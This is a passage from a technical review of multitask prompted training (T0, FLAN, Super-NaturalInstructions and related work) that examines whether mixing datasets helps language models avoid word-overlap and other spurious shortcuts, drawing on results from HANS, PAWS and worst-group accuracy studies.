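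T0 is a single model trained with four tasks held out at once. Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each task cluster they tested, using only the other clusters. For the NLI tests they also left out the paraphrase datasets, so those models could not have learned the word-overlap shortcut from Quora Question Pairs and carried it over to NLI, as T0 may have.

FLAN's mixture also dilutes large datasets more than T0's does. A dataset gains no extra weight for examples beyond the first 3,000, so one with 400,000 examples gets the same weight as one with 3,000. If all 62 datasets reached that limit, each would supply 1.6% of the training examples. If the dilution claim is right, FLAN should be less likely than T0 to rely on a shortcut that works in only one large dataset, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

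Zero-shot FLAN scored higher than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The FLAN researchers used whichever template had scored best on a development set for this comparison, whereas the T0 researchers avoided choosing prompts by score. FLAN also beat LaMDA-PT on most datasets, but on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. Those tasks amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph, which language models already do in pretraining, so instructions add little.

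To find out how much the instructions contributed, Wei and colleagues trained one model on inputs and outputs alone and another on inputs labelled with the task and dataset names. Both did much worse than FLAN on held-out tasks, so training on many tasks was not enough by itself. However, the first model was given instructions only at test time, and the unfamiliar format may explain part of its lower performance.

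Wei and colleagues also varied the number of clusters. They held out NLI, commonsense reasoning and questions that a model must answer from memory, then added seven other clusters one at a time, starting with the largest. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. They caution that the experiment cannot show which cluster helped most. Each cluster also added more datasets, so the gains could come from more varied tasks, more datasets or both.

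### Conflicting results for small models

Wei and colleagues repeated the training at five model sizes. The training raised scores on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left over to learn to follow instructions in general.

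T0's results do not fit this explanation, because multitask prompted training helped even the version with 3 billion parameters. The full-sized T0, with 11 billion parameters, also beat FLAN on CB and RTE but did worse on Winogrande and ANLI. Sanh, Webson and colleagues proposed two reasons for the conflict. First, T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, whereas FLAN's base model had been pretrained only to predict the next token. Second, T0's prompts varied more in length and style than FLAN's, which might also explain why extra prompts per dataset helped T0 but made almost no difference to FLAN. They left both ideas to future work.

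Later experiments at least partly support the first idea. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) pretrained models with several combinations of architecture and objective on 168 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on T0's mixture. Before fine-tuning, a decoder-only model trained on next-token prediction had the best zero-shot scores. After fine-tuning, the best was an encoder-decoder model pretrained by gap-filling, like T5. The researchers matched the models by amount of computation, which gave the encoder-decoder 11 billion parameters and the decoder-only models 4.8 billion, so size could account for some of the difference.

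A second comparison in the same paper avoids that problem. It uses two decoder-only models, each pretrained on 219 billion tokens. One predicted the next token throughout, while the other switched to gap-filling for the last 51 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on T0's mixture, the model that switched did clearly better. That model could also use the whole prompt at once instead of only the preceding tokens, but giving the other model the same ability during fine-tuning made no meaningful difference.

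*Model-Generated Pretraining Signals Improves Zero-Shot Generalization of Text-to-Text Transformers* (2023) also suggests that pretraining matters. A 775-million-parameter model, pretrained with a different method and fine-tuned on T0's mixture, averaged 57.97% on T0's 11 held-out datasets, compared with 50.97% for the 3-billion-parameter version of T0. Together these experiments show that pretraining affects performance after multitask prompted training. They do not show why FLAN's smaller models got worse, because none of the experiments used FLAN's prompts.

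There is less evidence on prompt diversity. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model separately on FLAN's original collection and on T0's full pool of prompts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the model scored 46.1% when trained on T0's pool and 41.4% when trained on FLAN's collection. On BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult tasks, it scored higher with FLAN's collection, 28.1% against 26.0%. The two collections contain different datasets as well as different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prompt diversity. A better test would be to format the same datasets with each set of prompts and train a small decoder-only model on each version.

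### From dozens of tasks to more than a thousand

In *ZeroPrompt*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) were the first to report training on about a thousand tasks. They combined 80 public Chinese datasets with more than 1,000 from their company's own products, and trained models of three sizes on up to 800 of the company's tasks. The table gives the models' average scores on other tasks from the same company.

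| Model size (parameters) | 100 tasks, 128 examples per class | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples per class | 800 tasks, 128 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The largest model led the smallest by 14.3 points with 100 training tasks, but by only 2.1 with 800. Xu and colleagues concluded that adding tasks can replace adding parameters and can make training 30 times more efficient. That figure is the ratio of the two model sizes (12 / 0.4), since the computation needed to process a given amount of text grows roughly in proportion to a model's parameters. It excludes the cost of labelling hundreds of extra datasets, which the company already had.

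The last two columns of the table use the same total number of examples, so the difference between them shows the effect of task variety. Spreading the examples over ten times as many tasks raised the smallest model's score by 4.8 points and the largest model's by 0.7.

ZeroPrompt's main experiment mostly measured transfer to new datasets for types of task seen in training, whereas T0 and FLAN were tested on types left out of training. The company's tasks fall into six types, and the experiment used all six for both training and testing. When Xu and colleagues held out two whole types, adding training tasks still helped. On the public datasets, however, the average score did not rise steadily as they added company tasks, and they limit their conclusion to cases where the training and test tasks are similar.

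In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built a more varied collection of 1,616 tasks in 76 categories. Each task has a written definition and several worked examples. They held out 12 categories for testing and removed any training task drawn from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 English training tasks. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer. Their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on the English test tasks, compared with 52.1 for OpenAI's much larger InstructGPT. The standard prompt included two worked examples, so these scores are not zero-shot.

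Using a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers then trained on random subsets of the 757 tasks and found that the score grew log-linearly, which means that it follows a curve of the form

score(n) = a + b log₂ n

where n is the number of training tasks and a and b are constants. Each doubling of n adds b points. Going from 400 tasks to 800 would therefore help no more than going from 50 to 100, even though it takes eight times as many new tasks.

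Model size mattered in this experiment. Scores rose consistently from the smallest T5 model to the largest, which Wang and colleagues say contradicts Xu and colleagues' claim in ZeroPrompt. The difference may come from the test tasks. In ZeroPrompt, the small models fitted the supervised tasks about as well as the large ones but were worse at predicting ordinary text. Fitting the training tasks may be enough when the test tasks closely resemble them, while performance on a new category of task probably depends more on what a model learned in pretraining.

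The two studies also differ on how many examples each task needs. Tk-Instruct stopped improving at 64 examples per task, whereas ZeroPrompt's smallest model gained 12 points when it had ten times as many examples per class and slightly fewer tasks.

Longpre and colleagues increased the number of tasks to 1,836 by combining FLAN's datasets, T0's pool, Super-NaturalInstructions and other sources. They trained T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of these tasks, starting with eight. Scores on tasks in the mixture peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and lost less. On MMLU, which was not in the mixture, scores kept rising log-linearly up to the full 1,836 tasks for every model size except the smallest. The researchers warn against assuming that more than 1,800 tasks would bring further gains without attention to their diversity and quality.

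This larger collection is in one respect a weaker test of transfer than FLAN was. It includes NLI datasets, so models trained on it can no longer be said to have had no exposure to NLI. MMLU is a new dataset, but its questions are multiple-choice, a format the collection covers heavily.

*OPT-IML* (2022) applied a similar method to a decoder-only model with 30 billion parameters and reported mixed results from adding whole categories of task. Zero-shot scores on held-out categories improved, but scores with five examples in the prompt tended to fall. The model already performed well with examples in the prompt, so it may have had less to gain.

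### Related tasks and the number of tasks

These scaling curves do not show that the number of tasks itself matters, because a larger random subset is also more likely to contain a task that closely resembles a test task. If exactly one of the 757 English tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions were useful for a given test task, a random 100 would include it 13% of the time and a random 400 would include it 53% of the time. Averaged over many test tasks, scores would rise with the number of training tasks even if each test task depended on a single related one.

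Longpre and colleagues provide more direct evidence by removing one source at a time from a mixture that gave every source equal weight. The middle column shows results on reasoning tests in which the model writes out its steps (a *chain of thought*).

| Training mixture | Chain-of-thought tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| Without FLAN's original datasets | 38.6 | 45.7 |
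| Without T0's datasets that FLAN lacked | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Without Super-NaturalInstructions | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 29.1 | 46.8 |

Super-NaturalInstructions supplies about 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks, yet removing it lowered the MMLU score by only half a point. Removing the much smaller set of extra T0 datasets lowered it by 2.6 points. Chain-of-thought data made up few of the tasks, but removing it lowered the score on chain-of-thought tests by 12.3 points. A source's content mattered more than the number of tasks it added. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a model may stop benefiting from many tasks from one source, and Super-NaturalInstructions uses the same layout for every task.

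The form of the prompts also had a large effect. Removing the templates that reverse a task lowered zero-shot accuracy on MMLU from 50.3% to 41.7% but did not change accuracy on trained tasks. Longpre and colleagues also estimate that their collection includes about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks, but their 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on MMLU than the largest OPT-IML model, which has 175 billion parameters. They think differences in templates and prompt formats may be the main reason on the training side, though the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

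Han, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned multilingual T5 models on either T0's English pool or a new collection of 51 Korean datasets, then tested them on held-out tasks in the other language. Training in the other language still raised average scores substantially, and on several tasks it worked about as well as training in the test language. The Korean collection was especially useful for sentiment analysis and the English one for sentence completion, whichever language the test used. The researchers concluded that training on relevant tasks matters more than training in the test language.

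A model fine-tuned only on Korean datasets cannot have learned from them that the English word "not" often marks a contradiction. It could still have learned to associate negation with contradiction, or to treat sentences that share words as having the same meaning, and a multilingual model might apply either shortcut in English.

### Evidence on shortcuts in the scaling studies

The scaling curves for FLAN, Tk-Instruct, OPT-IML and the Flan collection plot averages of ordinary test scores. A model could raise these scores by learning the tasks better or by learning shortcuts that the training and test datasets share. Two of the task-scaling studies include results that bear on which of these happens.

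Wang and colleagues tested two simple rules to look for possible shortcuts in their data. One copies the answer from an example in the prompt, and the other copies the input. Copying an example's answer scored 28.5 on the English tasks, against 32.3 for T0 and 62.0 for Tk-Instruct. On the non-English tasks it scored 50.3, which makes GPT-3's 51.3 look much less impressive. These results do not show whether any of the models used the rule. T0 may have scored low because the prompt style was unfamiliar, as the researchers suspect.

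ZeroPrompt's results include PAWS-X, a translation of PAWS into several languages, including Chinese. PAWS-X is a challenge set, though Xu and colleagues do not discuss it as one. Multitask training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on two ordinary sentence-similarity datasets from about 44 to 77.9 and 79.9. On PAWS-X the score rose only from 48.1 to 54.9, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. This gap would be consistent with the model having learned to judge similarity largely by shared words. But the training mixture included three sentence-similarity datasets and no paraphrase dataset, and PAWS-X is also harder. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on PAWS-X examples scored only 53.5.

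Although 64 examples per task are enough for transfer, a sample that small can easily miss rare counterexamples. Tu and colleagues counted only 247 among the roughly 400,000 pairs in Quora Question Pairs, so a random sample of 64 pairs would include one only about 4% of the time. A mixture of small samples from many datasets could therefore transfer well to new tasks while giving the model almost no counterexamples to learn from.

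### Instruction-tuned models compared with their base models

More recently, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) examined whether instruction tuning still helps when the questions change. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, they tested 16 openly available models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions on school mathematics, harder mathematics and MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations.

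On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% without examples in the prompt, and the instruction-tuned version scored 32.7 points lower. With eight worked examples, the gap shrank to about 4 points (95.4% against 91.5%). The tuned model could evidently solve most of the problems, so its low zero-shot score was probably due more to the prompt or the form of its answers than to weak mathematics.

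On MedCalc, again without examples, the base version scored higher than the tuned version by 6.8 points for Llama 3 70B, 6.1 for Kimi-K2 and 9.9 for Qwen3-14B. The tuned version scored higher by 4.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3.1. So instruction tuning helped some models in the new domain and hurt others.

The way Munjal and colleagues scored and sampled the answers makes these gaps hard to interpret. They used Pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of being right, the chance of passing is

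1 − (1 − p)²⁰

A model that is right in only 10% of its attempts would pass 88% of the time. The measure therefore favours a model that produces varied answers over one that repeats the same mistake. The base models also used a method that starts each attempt with a different token, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that their study cannot identify which part of instruction tuning causes the effects. Current instruction tuning often includes training on human preferences, so the results do not apply directly to multitask mixtures like those of T0 and FLAN.

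The closest they come to testing for shortcuts is with Math-Perturb Hard, which alters problems from the harder mathematics set, Math-500, so that a memorised solution pattern no longer works. The instruction-tuned Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% on the original set to 76.3% on the altered one, and the tuned Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8% to 22.2%. Some reliance on memorised patterns would produce such a drop, but so would an increase in the problems' difficulty. The drop could be attributed to instruction tuning only if the base models lost less on the same altered problems.

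## Mixing datasets and testing for word-overlap shortcuts

About a year before FLAN and T0 appeared, Tu and colleagues trained models on one dataset, either alone or together with related datasets, and compared the results on HANS and PAWS, the challenge sets for word overlap. Most of the scaling studies left out this kind of test. The models used no prompts and were always tested on a task they had trained on, so the experiments give direct evidence on the dilution claim but only indirect evidence about held-out tasks.

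### Separate classifiers on a shared model

Each experiment had a *target dataset*, either MNLI or QQP, and several *auxiliary datasets*. For MNLI, the auxiliaries were SNLI (549,000 examples), QQP (364,000) and PAWS (60,000). For QQP, they were MNLI (393,000), SNLI and HANS (30,000). The challenge set for each task served as training data for the other, but no model trained on the challenge set used to test it.

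The researchers started from BERT or RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. All the datasets shared this pretrained network, but each had its own classifier, a final layer that converts the network's output into scores for that dataset's labels. Training on one dataset could affect the answers on another only by changing the shared network.

Every model trained for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and the researchers kept the version that did best on ordinary validation examples. They repeated each run with five random seeds and reported the averages:

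| Model and training data | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Quora) | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, target only | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| BERT-base, with auxiliaries | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, target only | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, with auxiliaries | 86.4 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 51.7 | 57.7 |

The first two columns of scores are for models with MNLI as the target and the other three for models with QQP.

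Mixing datasets raised both models' PAWS scores by 9 to 10 points on the Quora pairs and 5 to 8 points on the Wikipedia pairs, but the scores remained low. Only about 30% of the Quora pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 70% on them. Zhang and colleagues had raised BERT to 85% by adding pairs from the PAWS training set to its training data.

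On HANS, mixing helped BERT but not RoBERTa. A larger RoBERTa did not improve either, scoring 77.1% without the auxiliary datasets and 75.7% with them. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may already learn enough from the counterexamples in MNLI.

BERT's gain on HANS is also less certain than the paper suggests. The single-task score of 62.5% appears in two tables, with a standard deviation of 3.4 in one and 0.2 in the other. The researchers report that the gain is significant at p < 0.001, which is consistent with the smaller deviation. With the larger one, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.01. The larger deviation is more plausible, because scores on two of the three parts of HANS varied by almost 5 points between runs, and those variations would have to cancel almost exactly to leave an overall deviation of 0.2.

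Most of the gain came from one part of HANS:

| Part of HANS | BERT alone | BERT with auxiliaries | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa with auxiliaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap (same words, any order) | 75.8 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Constituent (a grammatical unit of the premise) | 59.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| Subsequence (an unbroken stretch of the premise) | 52.7 | 53.1 | 63.9 | 63.5 |

About four-fifths of BERT's improvement came from the lexical-overlap part, and its accuracy on subsequences stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. If mixing had taught BERT to compare meanings in general, all three parts should have improved. Tu and colleagues point out that 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI are lexical-overlap cases, so the model improved most where its target data already contained the most exceptions to the rule.

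### Removing the counterexamples

At this stage, the gains had two possible explanations. The auxiliary datasets, particularly the challenge sets, might have discouraged the shortcut directly, or they might have made the shared network better at learning from the few counterexamples in the target dataset.

Tu and colleagues first left out one auxiliary dataset at a time. With QQP as the target, leaving out HANS lowered BERT's PAWS score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. With MNLI as the target, the HANS score fell by 3.6 points without PAWS, 5.0 without QQP and 1.3 without SNLI. The challenge sets were no more useful than ordinary datasets. This is surprising if the gains came from seeing the overlap rule fail in another task, since HANS contains 15,000 examples where the rule fails.

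They then removed the counterexamples themselves. These are the PAWS scores for BERT with QQP as the target:

| Removed from the training mixture | PAWS (Quora) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 | |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2 | −7.7 |
| 228 random examples from QQP | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 random examples from MNLI | 45.0 | −0.9 |

The 228 pairs of non-paraphrases made of the same words are about 0.06% of QQP (elsewhere the paper gives the number as 247). Without them, the multitask model's lead over the single-task model fell from 9.8 points to 2.1. Tu and colleagues conclude from this that mixing datasets helps a model learn from counterexamples already in the target data, but does not enable it to extrapolate to patterns it has never seen.

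The QQP result is strong evidence that the target's own counterexamples matter, but two features of the design weaken the rest of the conclusion. First, the single-task model that scored 36.1% had all of QQP's counterexamples, and the matching comparison would be with a single-task model that had lost them too. If that model scored below 36.1%, mixing would still be adding more than 2.1 points. Second, removing counterexamples from MNLI is a poor test of whether counterexamples in auxiliary data help, because HANS was still in the mixture with 15,000 of them. The reported runs removed either HANS or the 727 MNLI examples, never both, so each could have made up for the loss of the other.

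A further experiment, without mixing datasets, shows how much the models depended on counterexamples in MNLI. The researchers removed non-entailed examples from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, or about 25,000 examples, most of the pretrained models scored at chance level on HANS. Removing the same number at random did not have this effect.

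The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on the pattern. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on part of HANS, all of them quickly reached 100% accuracy on the rest. With the same amount of PAWS data, they improved slowly and had difficulty reaching 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. A few hundred counterexamples may be enough for a model to learn that "the doctors visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctors" differ in meaning, but too few for it to learn the range of rewordings in PAWS.

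### A challenge to the counterexample account

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models on all of MNLI, then again on about 66,000 examples that a very simple model had failed to learn or had learned and forgotten. For BERT, the second stage raised accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 29.3% to 55.9%. The 66,000 examples are rich in counterexamples, so one would expect those to be responsible for the gain.

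Rajaee and colleagues removed 782 non-entailed examples with full overlap from the second stage, and the score fell only to 50.3%. Removing 6,350 examples with at least 80% overlap gave 51.1%. RoBERTa's score fell more, from 69.7% to 66.1% with the first removal and 60.8% with the second, but remained well above its starting point of 48.2%. They infer that counterexamples are not the main reason the method works.

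The two sets of results are compatible. In this experiment the models had already trained on every counterexample in the first stage, whereas Tu and colleagues removed the counterexamples from training entirely. A model may need to see counterexamples at some point, but not again in the second stage. The other examples in that stage might help the model use what it had already learned, much as auxiliary datasets did for BERT.

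*Looking at the Overlooked* also shows how little of the overlap problem HANS covers. Rajaee and colleagues sorted SNLI examples by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and tested BERT trained on MNLI. At full overlap, it got 99.7% of entailed pairs right but only 13.3% of non-entailed ones. When overlap was at least 80% but not complete, the figures were 92.9% and 83.0%, so most of the bias had gone. The bias reversed when overlap was below 20% but above zero. BERT then got 96.7% of non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of entailed ones, because it tended to treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. Three methods that improved HANS scores had almost no effect on this reverse bias. A better HANS score after mixing datasets could therefore mean that a model has learned an exception for complete overlap while still relying on overlap elsewhere.

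### Adding more data for the same task

Combining several NLI datasets does not necessarily weaken the overlap shortcut. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) report that a large RoBERTa model trained on MNLI alone scored 78.1% on HANS. Adding ANLI gave 77.9%, and adding a fact-checking dataset recast as NLI gave 76.1%. Adding both SNLI and ANLI more than doubled the training data but raised the score only to 78.7%.

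A model trained only on the new dataset, WANLI, did much better, scoring 89.3%, even though WANLI's roughly 103,000 training examples make it a quarter of MNLI's size. Liu and colleagues started with the MNLI examples on which a model's confidence in the right answer had fluctuated most during training. They had GPT-3 write new examples with the same patterns of reasoning, which crowd workers labelled and sometimes revised. They think the original MNLI examples they chose include many that contradict shortcuts, which would explain why imitating them helped.

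Adding MNLI to WANLI lowered the HANS score to 82.0%. MNLI made up 79% of the mixture, so the overlap rule would still have worked on most of the examples where it applied.

### What this implies for held-out tasks

Tu and colleagues found that mixing datasets made the counterexamples in the target task's training data more useful. A held-out task has no target training data, so it cannot benefit in the same way. T0's training may have improved its answers on NLI for other reasons, but these experiments give no grounds for expecting it to correct an NLI shortcut this way.

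Pretraining alone does not seem to produce the overlap shortcut. Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT, prompted for NLI before any fine-tuning, scored 57.5% on the entailed half of HANS and 53.1% on the non-entailed half. It showed little bias, but also little ability to do the task. QQP is the more likely source of the shortcut in T0.

Leaving QQP out of the auxiliary data lowered BERT's HANS score by 5 points, although scores varied by almost 4 points between runs. If QQP had mainly passed on the overlap shortcut, the score should have risen, so QQP apparently did more good than harm. This finding may not carry over to T0. BERT had its own NLI training data, which included counterexamples to prevent a habit from QQP from taking hold. It also had a separate classifier for each task, so a tendency to answer "paraphrase" could not directly become a tendency to answer "entailment". T0 can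 answer "yes" in both tasks, which could make it easier to transfer both the shortcut and the lessons of PAWS, which is also in its training mixture.

A direct test would be to train two prompted models on mixtures that exclude NLI and differ only in whether the paraphrase datasets include the counterexamples, then compare the models' HANS scores. Tu and colleagues could not run this test with their design because a separate NLI classifier has to train on NLI examples before it can give answers.

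### Larger models and longer training

Mixing datasets is one of several changes that can improve scores on challenge sets. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base raised the HANS score by 11.6 points, twice the gain from mixing, and BERT-large scored 8.9 points above BERT-base. On PAWS, however, RoBERTa-large scored only 39.5%, while RoBERTa-base scored 42.6% without auxiliary data and 51.7% with it.

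*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) examined model size and training time more closely. It trained models on MNLI alone and tested them on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after one epoch and after six. The table gives the median of six runs, with separate scores for items where the overlap rule is right and where it is wrong.

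| Model | Epochs | MNLI | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

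Scores on MNLI hardly changed, so ordinary testing would have missed most of this improvement. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the gap between the last two columns, which shrank for every model with training. The gap can be misleading on its own, because BERT-base closed most of it by getting many more of the easy items wrong. Its average over the two halves rose only from about 50% to 53%, so it had largely stopped using the overlap rule but had learned little to replace it. RoBERTa-base kept almost all its accuracy on the easy items while improving by 67 points on the hard ones.

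These gains did not extend to paraphrase. After six epochs on QQP, RoBERTa-base got 90.1% of the paraphrases in PAWS right but only 21.9% of the non-paraphrases, and RoBERTa-large did little better on the non-paraphrases, with 23.9%. The best model, ELECTRA-large, got 42.0% of them right. After training with auxiliary data, RoBERTa-base scored 51.7% overall. If it still got about 90% of the paraphrases right, it must have got about 37% of the non-paraphrases right. It would then be relying meaningfully less on the shortcut, but would still be wrong on most of the pairs designed to expose it.

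The evidence on training time is less consistent. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's HANS score kept rising until about the tenth epoch, long after its MNLI score had levelled off, because the model took longer to fit the counterexamples than the rest of the data. Rajaee and colleagues compared three epochs with twenty and found a gain of only 1.9 points for BERT and none for RoBERTa. Bandel and colleagues measured their gain from the end of the first epoch, so much of it may have come in the second and third.

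Larger models and longer training may help for the same reason that mixing datasets does. Bandel and colleagues tested the models on ordinary sentences before fine-tuning, using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The large models' perplexity was 4 to 8% lower than the small models' on probable sentences and 15 to 33% lower on improbable ones. They suggest that a larger model is better at learning from rare cases of all kinds, including the few training examples that contradict a shortcut.

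Model size seriously complicates any claim about multitask prompted training. RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, answered 92.4% of the hard lexical-overlap items correctly after training on MNLI alone. T0 has about 30 times as many parameters. If a multitask model of that size did well on HANS, researchers would need to compare it with an equally large model trained on a single task before crediting the mixture.

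*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* covers only word overlap. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) tested other shortcuts in text classification, such as casual language that goes with high ratings in beer reviews. It compared BERT with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not always more robust. Some smaller models trained with methods designed to resist shortcuts did better than the Llama models.

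The choice of training method also has mixed effects. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that train on preferences between answers. The degree of spurious correlation in the synthetic training data was either 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was best on every task. The preference-based methods were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning.

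### Worst-group accuracy and shared features

*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) says that researchers have rarely studied spurious correlations in multitask models, and warns that training on conflicting tasks can make a model generalise worse than training on a single task. *Worst-group accuracy* is one way to measure a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Researchers group the test examples by label and by whether the spurious feature is present, then report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For MultiNLI, three labels and the presence or absence of a negation word give six groups. A model that takes "not" as a sign of contradiction will do badly on entailed pairs that contain a negation, even if its average score is high.

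In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) took their auxiliary task from the target dataset, whereas Tu and colleagues added other labelled datasets. The model had to fill in hidden words or parts of images, as it had in pretraining. With this task alone, worst-group accuracy in detecting toxic comments rose from 51.6% to 58.3% on a small set of online comments, with a standard deviation of about 6 points in each case. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird, worst-group accuracy stayed at 80.1%.

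The researchers then added a penalty on the size of the last shared layer's outputs, which limits how much information that layer can carry. When group labels were used to choose the best version of each model, this combination raised worst-group accuracy from 67.6% to 69.7% on MultiNLI, from 61.3% to 68.2% on the full set of comments and from 85.4% to 87.5% on Waterbirds. A method that uses group labels throughout training reached 78.0% on MultiNLI, so most of the gap remained.

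A small simulation illustrates why the penalty might matter. Each example has a core feature, which depends on the true label, and a spurious feature, which agrees with the label in 90% of the training data. The spurious feature is less noisy, with a variance of 0.1 around its mean against 0.6 for the core feature, so a model trained only to predict the label tends to rely on it. The auxiliary task is to recover each feature after the researchers add noise with a variance of 1. When both features have means of +1 or −1, the best weight for recovering a feature with variance σ² is

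w = (σ² + 1) / (σ² + 2)

This gives 1.6 / 2.6 ≈ 0.62 for the core feature and 1.1 / 2.1 ≈ 0.52 for the spurious one, so the auxiliary task favours the core feature. With a tight limit on the shared layer, adding the auxiliary task raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 94%. With a loose limit, adding it lowered worst-group accuracy from 48% to zero, because the model had room for both features and could keep using the spurious one to predict the label.

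The loose limit resembles the mixed strategy in the four-dataset example, where a model uses overlap for dataset A and meaning elsewhere. This suggests that an auxiliary task weakens a shortcut only if the task favours better features and the model cannot easily keep separate features for each task. A very large language model may have enough room for both, and a paraphrase dataset with its own overlap artifact would favour the wrong feature for NLI. This is an extrapolation from a two-feature linear model, and Kulkarni and colleagues did not test prompted mixtures. They found that their method depends on pretraining. When they trained on Waterbirds from scratch without group labels, their method had a worst-group accuracy of 1.65%, against 4.5% for ordinary training.

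### Training on many shortcuts at once

Tu and colleagues concluded that models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from their training data. A later experiment with images suggests that they sometimes can, if the training data contain enough different kinds of counterexample. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about pictures. They began with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 in which a misleading feature seemed to have caused the error. In one kind of case, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model says that it is raining.

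The researchers checked each case by generating ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a case only if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse when the feature was present. They then fine-tuned two open models on about 70% of the patterns and tested them on patterns not used in training. The table gives accuracy on original pictures with unseen misleading features and on ordinary questions from the same sources.

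| Fine-tuning data | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original misleading pictures | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic misleading pictures | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic misleading and ordinary | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Random guessing would score about 41% on the misleading pictures. Training on synthetic examples of some patterns roughly doubled accuracy on others, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain. The smaller differences are uncertain because each test covers a fifth of the 124 patterns, with only about 25 original pictures.

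Of these conditions, fine-tuning on ordinary questions most resembles multitask prompted training, and it helped Llama only a little and Qwen not at all. Those questions came from several varied benchmarks, so variety alone was not enough. Counterexamples are a tiny share of a typical prompted mixture, but they made up all of the data in the most successful condition here. Yang and colleagues varied this share and found that a larger one raised accuracy on unseen misleading pictures but lowered it on ordinary questions.

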